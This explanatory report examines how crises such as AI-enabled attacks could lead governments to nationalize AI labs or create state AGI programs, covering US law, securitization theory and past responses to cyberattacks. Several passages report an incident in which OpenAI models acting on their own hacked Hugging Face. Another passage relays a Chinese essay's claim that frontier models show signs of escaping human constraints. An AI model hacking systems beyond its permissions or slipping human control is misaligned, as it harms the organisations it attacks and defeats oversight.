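# Security crises and AI-enabled attacks as triggers for state AGI programs

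## What is a state AGI program, and how could a crisis lead to one?

A state AGI program is a large effort, owned, run or directed by a government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. The most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time are called frontier AI. In the United States, private companies known as labs build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Besides researchers, a lab most needs compute, the computing power it uses to train a model and then run it for customers. Compute comes mostly from specialized chips in large data centers.

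The usual model for a state program is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites the proposal as an example of how the US government may seek more control over AI as it comes to see the technology as a national security matter. The government has so far left the labs in private hands, though it compared the Genesis Mission, a 2025 federal program for using AI in science, to the Manhattan Project.

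The main crises that could lead to a state AGI program are a major cyberattack carried out with AI, a war over Taiwan, proof of a rival's military breakthrough, and a serious AI accident. Taiwan matters because its factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. In a serious AI accident, an AI system causes grave harm that no one intended. Any of these events is a trigger if it leads a government to act when it would otherwise have acted later or never. The government may speed up AI development or slow it down, and in either case it may leave decisions with the companies or take them over itself.

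### The steps of state control

State control is a government's power over how labs build and release frontier AI and how people use it, regardless of who owns the labs. It comes in degrees, roughly as follows.

1. Voluntary access for testing. Labs let the government examine a model before release, and may refuse. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a 30-day channel of this kind, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo describes in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (summer 2026).
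2. Mandatory reporting. Labs must tell the government what they are training and what their safety tests found. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required this for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies never had to run any particular test, Hastings-Woodhouse notes, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
3. Approval before release. A lab needs permission to put a model on the market, as a drug company does. The June 2026 order rejects licensing, although an export order against Anthropic that year had a similar effect on the company's newest models.
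4. Directed work and priority claims on compute. The government tells a lab what to build, or goes to the front of the line for its chips and services. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with compulsion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).
5. A single project run by the state. The government gathers the leading researchers and most of the compute under its own command.
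6. Seizure of a company. The government takes a lab from its owners against their will.

The boundaries are unclear in practice. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access to new models and regular consultation before launches. Triolo thinks this is starting to resemble an informal pre-release review. A government could also arrive at a single state project without seizing any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse raises the possibility that a president might claim so much of the country's compute for a federal project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Whether this would survive without approval from Congress or the courts is disputed.

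### Speed and control

Acceleration is a response that adds money, compute or urgency to AI development. Restriction delays, limits or forbids developing, releasing or sharing AI. Either response can occur with companies or the state in charge.

A July 2025 White House order to speed up federal permits for data centers is acceleration under private control, since companies still decide what to train in them. The commission's Manhattan Project proposal is acceleration under state control. Restriction can also be private, as in 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, from general release and gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software. A bipartisan July 2026 bill would put restriction under state control by allowing the Department of Homeland Security to order the shutdown of AI systems capable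 of "catastrophic harm". The bill's sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models, acting on their own, hacked the AI startup Hugging Face, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

A government takeover meant to accelerate an AI lab could instead hold it back. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former technical employee of a frontier lab who writes as jhallard, describes a hypothetical case in which the Pentagon forces Anthropic to retrain a model so that it stops refusing military requests. The lab complies but takes twice as long as usual. A few senior researchers leave, and investors then lower their valuation of the company because of political risk. The government supports the company with loan guarantees and demands board seats in return, and the security clearances needed for classified work divide the staff. By the end,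 the state controls a lab that is no longer at the frontier.

The scenario depends on researchers being hard to replace and free to quit. jhallard concedes that labs are trying to automate their own research, and that a lab where a few executives oversee automated systems would be much easier for a government to manage. Coercion may therefore become easier over time, in which case a late crisis would threaten private control more than an early one.

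### Soft nationalization and staged escalation

Soft nationalization is a gradual rise in state control through rules, contracts and access rights, without a change of ownership. AI governance researchers adopted the term in 2024, partly to counter the expectation that Washington would eventually merge all the labs into a single project. They argue that buying the frontier labs would be expensive, since they are among the most valuable companies in the world, and that a forced purchase would meet fierce legal and political resistance. Officials would also worry that without competition among the labs, the US would lose its lead. A government can meet most of its security concerns with narrower, less expensive measures, such as inspectors inside the labs, clearances for key researchers, limits on who may buy a model, and permits for large clusters of chips. It would add more measures as its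 concerns grew and take ownership only as a last resort.

The minimum level of government control that counts as nationalization is unclear. Governments inspect and license most large industries, including aviation, but people don't call that nationalization. The term fits better once government measures together give officials a real say in what a lab builds or releases.

Other writers use "soft" differently. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies it to government equity stakes and profit-sharing deals. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials have reportedly held early talks with labs about federal shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, also treats equity stakes as an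 early step in nationalization, along with subsidies, dependence on government purchasing and export controls. A stake changes ownership, but it increases state control only if it comes with votes, a veto or informal influence. Thierer opposes all of these because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. That objection is strong against a state-backed champion but much weaker against a testing requirement that applies to every lab.

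Triolo expects Washington to escalate in stages. The first is visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of compute clusters. Conditional permission follows: the government gains a say over risky deployments, over who may use a model, and over any release of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In the stage after that, operational integration, labs run classified projects and the government has priority on chips and power. Hard nationalization becomes a serious option only if these arrangements fail to satisfy the government, or after a crisis. Triolo thinks the likeliest resting place is something like the defense industry, with private owners, cleared staff and government priority in an emergency. (China, where the state already steers its labs through licensing, procurement and party channels, starts from a different place.)

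Four triggers, in this account, could move Washington to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in cyber operations, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe.
- Officials lose visibility, for instance because they learn too late of a major training run or cannot evaluate it themselves.
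- The military comes to depend on frontier models for tasks such as targeting or strategic warning, and demands assured access and the right to override the company.
- A geopolitical shock occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough, or evidence that a rival has joined frontier models to its military or intelligence systems in a way that threatens the American advantage.

A Chinese breakthrough is an event, but military dependence builds up over years, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use arose without a crisis. Military dependence is therefore better understood as a pressure that makes other events more likely to matter. The list also omits a destructive attack or accident, although Triolo later names a catastrophic cyber or biological incident among the conditions for outright nationalization. This is all one analyst's judgment about a decision no American government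 has yet faced. Triolo's more testable claim is that soft nationalization will advance less through legislation than through improvised responses to successive disputes.

### What American law allows

The most important statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War. Three of its original seven titles survive. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes them: Title I allows the president to require companies to accept and prioritize defense contracts, Title III pays for more production through loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII contains general provisions. Biden's AI reporting rule relied on Title VII's power to gather information from industry.

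Compelling an AI lab to act would fall under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers within it. The government can require a company to fill government orders first for a product it already sells. Agencies do this routinely, and for an AI lab it would mean giving the government priority access to existing models. The president can also compel a company to accept new contracts, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. Washington used allocation to ration aluminum and copper in the Korean War and has seldom used it since. Before rationing a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military cannot get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

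It is unsettled whether these powers extend to a product that a company does not already make. In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, without the contract terms that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government if it seeks only the same model on different terms. An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend because it looks like a demand for a new product, which federal rules let a company refuse by default. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. No court had to decide, because the administration apparently dropped the threat and moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Lawfare reported. Threats can still work without a ruling, and other leading labs had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified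 work.

Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, explained that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the lapse. Congress later moved the deadline to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. The administration was still using the Act in late October, this time to raise fuel output, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to 2031 but limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. If it became law, a president would have to declare an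 emergency before compelling a lab to do national security work.

Two other bodies of law apply mainly to cross-border dealings. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president declare an emergency over a threat from abroad, then block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This power covers a lab's foreign investors and customers but gives the president little control over work that an American company does for Americans. The Supreme Court has read the statute narrowly, striking down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein thinks the same reasoning could threaten ambitious uses of the Defense Production Act, because judges are skeptical of claims to vast powers based on ambiguous wording.

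Export control law allows the Commerce Department to require a license before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad, or before a company shares them with foreign nationals in the United States. An export order can therefore stop a lab from serving much of its market, but it cannot make the lab build anything. Smugglers also get around chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that after the Biden administration extended the controls to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia.

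None of these laws gives the president a general power to take over an American lab, and in the leading case on acting without such a law, the president lost. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the order amounted to making law, which is the job of Congress. A separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson has since been more influential. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress supports the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. The steel seizure fell in the weakest category because Congress had considered granting a power to seize plants in labor disputes in 1947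 and decided against it.

Truman had more legal authority to take private property than a president has now. The Defense Production Act then let the president requisition property, though the government said the procedures were too slow for the emergency. Congress let that power expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A clause in the Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but Congress wrote it with factories and physical goods in mind.

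*Youngstown* would not stop a seizure that Congress had authorized, and a frightened Congress might authorize one quickly, though the Constitution would still require the government to compensate the owners. In that case, the Court ruled eight weeks after the seizure, and the owners got back the same mills they had lost. A government that held an AI lab for eight weeks could copy the weights of its models, which no ruling could fully undo.

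### How a crisis could move a government

A crisis can change what leaders believe about AI. For example, an attack may convince a skeptical official that AI can do serious damage. Sometimes an announcement is enough. Triolo argues that when Anthropic withheld Mythos as too dangerous for general release, it conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products. However, the same attack could persuade one official that the country needs stronger models for its defense and another that the labs should stop training them.

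A crisis can also remove political obstacles for leaders who already know what they want. Opponents fear being blamed for inaction, and legislatures move faster. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Congress passed the Defense Production Act by September, giving Truman powers over wages, prices and private property that would have been hard to imagine before the invasion. The obstacles can return when the emergency passes. In 1953, as the war ended, Congress let four of the act's seven titles lapse.

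Third, a crisis could make an existing plan usable. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, an existing AI bill, and for new language in it on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, which Triolo reads as an early sign of contingency planning. When a crisis works this way, the response depends heavily on which plans already exist, so a state AGI program is more likely if someone has already designed one.

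### Telling a trigger from an event that merely came first

State control of AI has also grown without crises. Biden's reporting rule, for example, did not follow an attack or accident. When state control is already growing, some event will nearly always come shortly before each new measure, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the event caused the measure. Judging the event's effect requires estimating what the government would have done without it, and when. Nobody can observe that directly, but some evidence bears on it.

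Dates are the easiest evidence to check. If officials had already drafted, scheduled or budgeted for a measure, the event can at most have hastened or altered it. The FRONTIER Act existed before Subramanyam asked for the containment language, so the Hugging Face hack could have triggered that language without triggering the bill. A genuine response should also deal with what went wrong. The proposed shutdown power meets this test, since the hack involved AI systems acting on their own. The fact that its sponsors cited the hack is weaker evidence, because politicians use whatever is in the news to support what they wanted anyway. Stronger evidence would be someone with the power to block a measure changing sides and giving the event as the reason, or internal records showing that the decision depended on it. The case is weaker if similar events elsewhere led to nothing, or if other governments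 took the same step without any such event.

A recent case from outside AI meets most of this test. In June 2026, Trump used the Defense Production Act to raise weapons output after the war with Iran had depleted American munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). The connection is physical because the new production would replace missiles used in the war. Even so, the Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request sought $5.6 billion for missile and munitions production under the same Act, and the question remains how much of the expansion officials had planned before the fighting began.

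The AI cases of 2026 are harder to judge, partly because many of them are still bills, which show that some legislators wanted to act. The Hugging Face hack would count as a full trigger only if it led to a law or order that the government would otherwise have issued later or not at all.

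## How does a technology come to be treated as a security threat?

Officials may treat an attack or accident as a crime, an engineering fault or a gap in regulation, none of which would justify taking over an AI lab. Treating it as a threat to the nation's survival might justify a takeover. International relations scholars use the term "securitization" for presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify exceptional measures, and they have built a theory of how it works.

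Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, developed the idea in the 1990s, including in a chapter of *On Security* (1995). Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde then set out the standard version in *Security* (1998). Scholars at the time disagreed about whether security studies should cover only military matters or also the economy and the environment. *Security* responded that almost any issue can become a security issue if people handle it in a certain way. This approach became known as the Copenhagen School.

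### From a claim to an exceptional measure

A securitization begins when a speaker, usually someone in authority such as a president or a general, claims that a threat could destroy something that has to survive and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. Theorists call the threatened thing the referent object. It is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a way of life or the human species. If an audience accepts the claim, the speaker can break rules that would normally apply, for instance by governing in secret or seizing property.

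Truman's seizure of the steel mills fits this pattern. Truman was the speaker, and he claimed that a strike would endanger the war effort, the referent object, by cutting off steel for the troops' weapons. Congress, one audience, took no action when he reported the seizure, and the Supreme Court rejected it.

Buzan and colleagues would call Truman's claim a securitizing move, an attempt to have something treated as an existential threat. Wæver had described such claims as speech acts, in which saying the words performs an action, such as making a promise or naming a ship. According to E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, which gives these examples, a move succeeds only when the audience accepts that the threat is existential. For Buzan and colleagues, the claim had to win enough support for leaders to be able to justify emergency measures, but the government did not have to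 adopt them.

People are more likely to accept a claim that a technology threatens security when the speaker holds a trusted position and follows the usual form of such claims, describing a grave danger, a point of no return and a way out. They are also more likely to accept it when the danger resembles things they already fear. A crisis matters mainly for this last reason, because an official who previously had to argue from forecasts can then point to the damage.

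### Objections to the theory

Thierry Balzacq, in *The Three Faces of Securitization* (2005), objected that the speech-act model treats security too much like a ceremony, in which the right words from the right person produce the result. Leaders have to persuade an audience, and their success depends on what it already believes and on what else is happening at the time. Some dangers also do harm regardless of what anyone calls them. Balzacq distinguished the moral support of the public from the formal support of a body that can authorize a measure, such as a legislature. A government can win one without the other. Paul Roe found in a 2008 article that Tony Blair's government won Parliament's formal support for invading Iraq in 2003 while much of the British public remained unconvinced.

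Defenders of the Copenhagen School can reply that the 1998 book already makes the success of a security claim depend on the audience and the circumstances. If so, the disagreement is mostly about emphasis, but Balzacq's version is more useful for AI because it requires the analyst to specify whose agreement counts. A president who wanted to direct a frontier lab might need a statute from Congress and a favorable court ruling. The president would also need the lab's researchers to stay, and they could reject the claim by resigning.

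The Paris School, associated with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, gives less weight to leaders' speeches than to the daily work of police, border and intelligence agencies. These agencies decide what counts as dangerous through their databases, watch lists and budget requests, often without any public claim that survival is at stake. Croft, in *European non traditional security theory*, calls this approach "insecuritization theory" and lists it among the most prominent European alternatives to American security studies.

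Soft nationalization looks much more like the routine practices the Paris School describes than like a dramatic speech, since its usual tools do not require anyone to declare an emergency. A critic of the Paris School can object that if every inspection or license counts as securitization, the word no longer separates security from ordinary regulation. The two accounts, one based on routine and the other on speech, also apply to different steps of state control. Agencies can introduce mandatory reporting or informal review through routine work, whereas seizing a company would almost certainly require a public claim that survival is at stake.

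### Threats to all of humanity

In a 2009 article, Buzan and Wæver added the idea of macrosecuritization, a security claim that operates on a scale larger than the state and organizes many smaller claims under it. During the Cold War, governments on each side treated local conflicts as part of a single struggle between communism and the West. Some macrosecuritizations present humanity as a whole as under threat, as with nuclear war and climate change. Warnings that AI could escape human control and kill or disempower everyone belong to this group.

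When a technology is said to threaten all of humanity, no world government exists to accept the claim and impose measures, so the great powers have to accept it together. Nathan Sears's dissertation *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023) examines why they often do not. Sears attributes this mainly to competition between the view that humanity is at risk and states must restrain themselves together, and the view that the nation is at risk and must stay ahead of its rivals. When the national view prevails, the shared effort tends to collapse, and governments take measures that can make the original danger worse.

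The attempt to put atomic energy under international control is the classic case. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over dangerous nuclear work, with inspections, and offered to give up its own bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. Both governments spoke of a danger to civilization, but each feared the other's bomb more than the technology itself. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first weapon in 1949. Great powers cooperated more successfully in 1987, when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although industry could find substitutes for those chemicals and no government was giving up a decisive weapon.

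AI is closer to the atomic case. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, argues that neither the United States nor China could currently accept an enforceable agreement on AI. The US government has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China cannot accept verification that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. These obstacles would remain even if both governments believed that advanced AI endangered everyone.

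### Studies of AI

Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) is the best-known application of the theory to AI. Zeng examined the Chinese central government's AI policy and how it presented AI to the rest of the country, and found that Beijing had securitized AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public behind its plans. Historical anxiety about falling behind in technology and the Communist Party's concern for its hold on power made the message easier to accept. Zeng also warned that the security framing could undermine China's AI goals.

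According to Zeng's study, Beijing used the language of threat to speed up AI development, years before any AI disaster. The audience was largely people whose effort Beijing needed, so their acceptance mattered even in a one-party state.

On existential risk, Gideon Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024) applied Sears's distinction to a single influential text. That June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had published *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that predicted the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and urged America to keep its lead over China. Futerman argued that the series also made a race more likely and cooperation harder, because it described superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as a contest between nations. Futerman relied on close reading, which can identify a securitizing move but cannot measure its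 effect. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended its Manhattan Project-like program a few months later, but the timing alone does not show that Aschenbrenner persuaded anyone on the commission.

Claims to speak for humanity can also serve national interests. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes American companies look both dangerous and indispensable, as the only ones able to control the systems. The center describes China's own slogan, that AI safety is a global public good, as a challenge to Western dominance as well as a call for shared governance.

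### Two texts from the autumn of 2026

Two official or semi-official texts from late 2026 allow a small test of the theory. One is the White House site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*. The other is "How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance" (*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*), an essay published under the name Qing Yuan (青原) on November 16 in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal.

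The White House site takes its vocabulary from *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that Trump signed on September 29. The order told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump had complained to the UN General Assembly a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his Truth Social followers choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence, and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order covers everything that American law defines as AI, including systems far weaker than what researchers call superintelligence. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress.

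Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" does not cite a threat as a reason for the change. Its rationale, according to the Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), is that today's systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and help Americans in science and medicine. Politico called the change a rebranding "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). If Politico is right, the White House was trying to make AI more attractive while others were calling it dangerous, which is nearly the opposite of securitization.

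The White House site comes closer to a security claim. It opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The table applies the theory's steps to this site and the Qiushi essay.

| | White House site | Qiushi essay |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The White House | Qing Yuan, in a leading Party journal |
| What is at stake | American leadership, with its economic and security rewards | Human survival, public safety, and poorer countries' access to AI |
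| Source of danger | Unnamed competitors | AI beyond human control, criminals, and "certain countries" |
| Claim about survival | None | One sentence, in terms of what could happen |
| Likely audience | American public, schools and companies | Party readers and foreign governments |
| Measures | Faster data center permits, technology exports, a federal science program, AI education | Red lines, risk monitoring, gradual cooperation, room for industry to experiment |
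| Exceptional measures | None | None |

By the 1998 standard, the White House site does not make even a securitizing move. It describes a contest and a prize, but no named rival and no danger to the nation's existence. An earlier White House page for the *AI Action Plan* had already described the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", followed by nearly the same sentence about setting global standards. This repetition fits the Paris School better than the Copenhagen School, because the administration now routinely presents whatever it is doing on AI as part of the race.

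Qing Yuan warns that AI could threaten human survival. Frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraints, according to the essay, and AI could develop goals that people did not intend during an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-improvement. But Qing Yuan spends much longer on other problems, such as the concentration of AI models and investment in a few rich countries. The proposed remedies are modest and do not include a pause. Qing Yuan proposes that states keep AI under human control, share tools for detecting risks, and begin by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

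Although Qing Yuan warns of a threat to human survival, the essay also accuses "certain countries" of *fan anquanhua*, roughly "over-securitization", or treating too much of AI as a security matter. It links this to export controls on AI. The shorter version on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), is more alarming because it keeps the passage on human survival but omits the proposed remedies.

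### Does the source of the threat predict the response?

Securitization theory suggests that leaders who say a rival threatens the nation will favor acceleration, because the remedy is to get ahead, while those who say the technology threatens everyone will favor restriction, because getting ahead would not help.

The American material loosely fits the first half of this prediction. The clearest case is Trump's November order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which cited a "race for global technology dominance" as grounds for a federal program to speed up science with AI. The newer site adds little evidence, because the three orders it features date from July and November 2025 and its language cannot have caused them. The hope of economic gain alone might also have produced the same policies.

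Qing Yuan presents AI as a danger to everyone but still wants development to continue. Zhong Yan (钟言) made a similar argument in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), published on Qiushi's website in July after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Zhong Yan treated losing control of AI as a real risk, but wrote that people should on no account refuse to develop or use it. Zhong Yan blamed the incident partly on America's market-led approach and its limited attention to safety.

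Fear of a rival can also lead to restriction, as when Washington keeps its export controls while trying to speed up AI at home. Conversely, someone who thinks superintelligence endangers everyone may conclude that a responsible country has to build it first. Aschenbrenner's argument combines fear of a rival with fear of the technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* contends that a "zero-sum, winner-takes-all" view of AI has taken hold in Washington and raises the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan. Where that view is strong, a warning about the technology can easily become another reason to build it quickly.

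Sears's work suggests that leaders restrict a technology that threatens everyone only if they expect their rivals to hold back too. This narrower prediction fits these cases better. Comparing two texts cannot settle the matter, because they differ in country, author and purpose as well as in the source of the threat they describe. Survey experiments offer a cleaner test because researchers can change the source of the threat and keep everything else the same.

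Neither kind of threat determines who should control AI. The idea of a race has supported both private data centers and the proposed Manhattan Project-like program. Worry about the technology need not lead to state control either. On the day Trump signed the renaming order, he also praised technology executives for a "morally binding" pact to regulate themselves, according to a Deadline report cited by Political Wire.

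## How have governments responded to major cyberattacks?

Governments have had more practice responding to major cyberattacks than to any other crisis that might lead to a state AGI program. The table covers eleven attacks that became known between 1988 and 2024, before the AI-enabled attacks of 2025 and 2026. WannaCry and NotPetya were self-spreading programs that locked or wiped computers, and Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon are Microsoft's names for two Chinese state hacking groups. A binding act here means an order, rule, criminal charge, court warrant or sanction with legal force. Delays run from the day the victim or the public learned of the attack, though some hackers had been inside the networks for years by then.

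| Attack | Damage | Time to public attribution | First binding act and its delay | State takeover of a private function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | Up to 6,000 computers clogged | 3 days, by the press | Indictment of the student who wrote it: 9 months | None |
| Estonia (2007) | Government, bank and news sites disrupted for about three weeks | Days; Estonia accused Russia but never proved it | Fine for one student: 9 months | None |
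| US military networks (2008) | Malware on classified systems | 22 months, to an unnamed foreign intelligence agency | Military ban on removable drives: weeks | None (the state owned the networks) |
| Sony Pictures (2014) | Computers wiped, emails and films leaked | 25 days, to North Korea | US sanctions: 39 days | None |
| WannaCry (2017) | More than 200,000 computers; British hospitals canceled appointments | 5 to 7 months, to North Korea | US charges and sanctions: 16 months | None |
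| NotPetya (2017) | About $10 billion | Days by Ukraine, almost 8 months by the US and Britain, to Russia | US sanctions: over 8 months | None |
| SolarWinds (2020) | Nine federal agencies and dozens of other organizations spied on | 23 days ("likely" Russian); 4 months (formal) | Order to federal agencies to disconnect the software: same day | None |
| Colonial Pipeline (2021) | Fuel shortages in 11 states and Washington, D.C. | 3 days, to a criminal group | Security directive to pipeline operators: 19 days | None |
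| Costa Rica (2022) | Tax and customs systems down; $125 million in losses by one estimate | The criminal group claimed it | National emergency: about 3 weeks | None |
| Volt Typhoon (2023) | Hidden access to power, water and transport networks | Same day, to China | Court warrant to clean hijacked routers: 7 months | Brief: the FBI deleted malware from private routers |
| Salt Typhoon (2024) | Call records stolen from at least nine US telecom companies | 1 month, to China | Security ruling for telecom companies: under 4 months | None |

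### SolarWinds and Executive Order 14028

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organizations use to monitor their computer networks. Hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. In February 2020 they began adding malicious code to a file that SolarWinds shipped in its regular updates. After a customer installed one, the code lay dormant for about two weeks, then collected information about the network and sent it to the hackers, who decided whether the victim was worth pursuing. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a malicious update, but SolarWinds estimated that the hackers went on to compromise fewer than 100. The hackers sought intelligence, though GAO noted that the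 same access would have let them do far more destructive things.

A private cybersecurity firm discovered the SolarWinds hacking campaign and announced it in December 2020. On December 13, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of SolarWinds' Orion software. In January 2021, officials said the hackers were likely Russian. On April 15, they named the Russian intelligence service responsible, and President Biden imposed sanctions on Russia and expelled ten of its diplomats.

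Biden's main domestic response to the SolarWinds breach was Executive Order 14028, signed on May 12, 2021, five months after the breach was discovered. *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), as the order is titled, worked mostly through federal purchasing. It called for contract terms that would make suppliers report the most severe incidents within three days. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had to write guidelines for secure software development, and vendors would have to attest that they followed them or lose federal sales. The order placed no new duties on companies that didn't sell to the government, and it gave officials no control over what SolarWinds or any other company built.

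*President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Dissent, 2021) reproduces a White House statement that cited SolarWinds, a breach of Microsoft's Exchange email servers and the Colonial Pipeline attack. The Colonial attack can't have had much effect on the order's contents, because it came five days before Biden signed and the order fills fifteen pages with detailed tasks and deadlines. SolarWinds is more likely to have triggered the order, since the sections on software suppliers deal with the route the hackers took.

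Much of what the order set up did not last. In 2022 and 2023 the White House budget office told agencies to collect the security attestations from their vendors (Davis Wright Tremaine, *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach*, 2026). The budget director withdrew that instruction in January 2026, calling the process "unproven and burdensome" (Vought, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, 2026). Agencies may still ask for attestations.

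The order also created a Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modeled on the agency that investigates plane crashes, and required it to examine SolarWinds first. The board never did so. ProPublica found that the Department of Homeland Security had it study a newly discovered software flaw instead, on the grounds that others had already examined SolarWinds closely. Senator Ron Wyden suspected that officials wanted to avoid documenting the government's own negligence. The board consisted of 15 volunteers, eight from government and seven from companies, with no full-time staff and no power to demand documents. It later published a harsh report on Microsoft's security, and Microsoft promised to adopt all of the board's recommendations.

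In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which halted the board's inquiry into Salt Typhoon (Digital Watch, *Trump administration ends Cyber Safety Review Board*). A group of senators protested that May in a letter that praised the board's fact-finding on several incidents, including SolarWinds (Office of Senator Warner, 2025).

### Colonial Pipeline and the pipeline directives

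On May 7, 2021, DarkSide, a Russian-speaking criminal group, launched a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, whose system supplied about 45% of the East Coast's fuel. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Colonial shut the pipeline down and paid 75 bitcoins. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told the Senate that the decision to pay was his alone (FCW, *Colonial CEO defends $4.3M ransomware payment*, 2021). Restarting took six days, and panic buying left gas stations short of fuel in 11 states and Washington, D.C., according to GBH (2021).

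The federal government never took charge of the Colonial Pipeline, and during the shutdown its agencies mostly helped from the outside. The first emergency measure, a Transportation Department declaration on May 9, loosened rules on moving fuel by road in 17 states, ClearanceJobs reported. The FBI (2021) publicly named DarkSide the next day. In June the Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins paid as ransom, by then worth $2.3 million, according to the law firm Kramer Levin's *DOJ Seizes Millions in Ransom Paid to Colonial Pipeline Hackers*.

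The lasting change came from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening. In 2007, Congress had told TSA to issue pipeline security rules if it judged them appropriate. TSA had issued only voluntary guidelines, and both the agency and the industry had long maintained that rules were unnecessary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021). The paper also cites a 2019 warning to Congress from the director of national intelligence about attacks that could shut pipelines for days or weeks.

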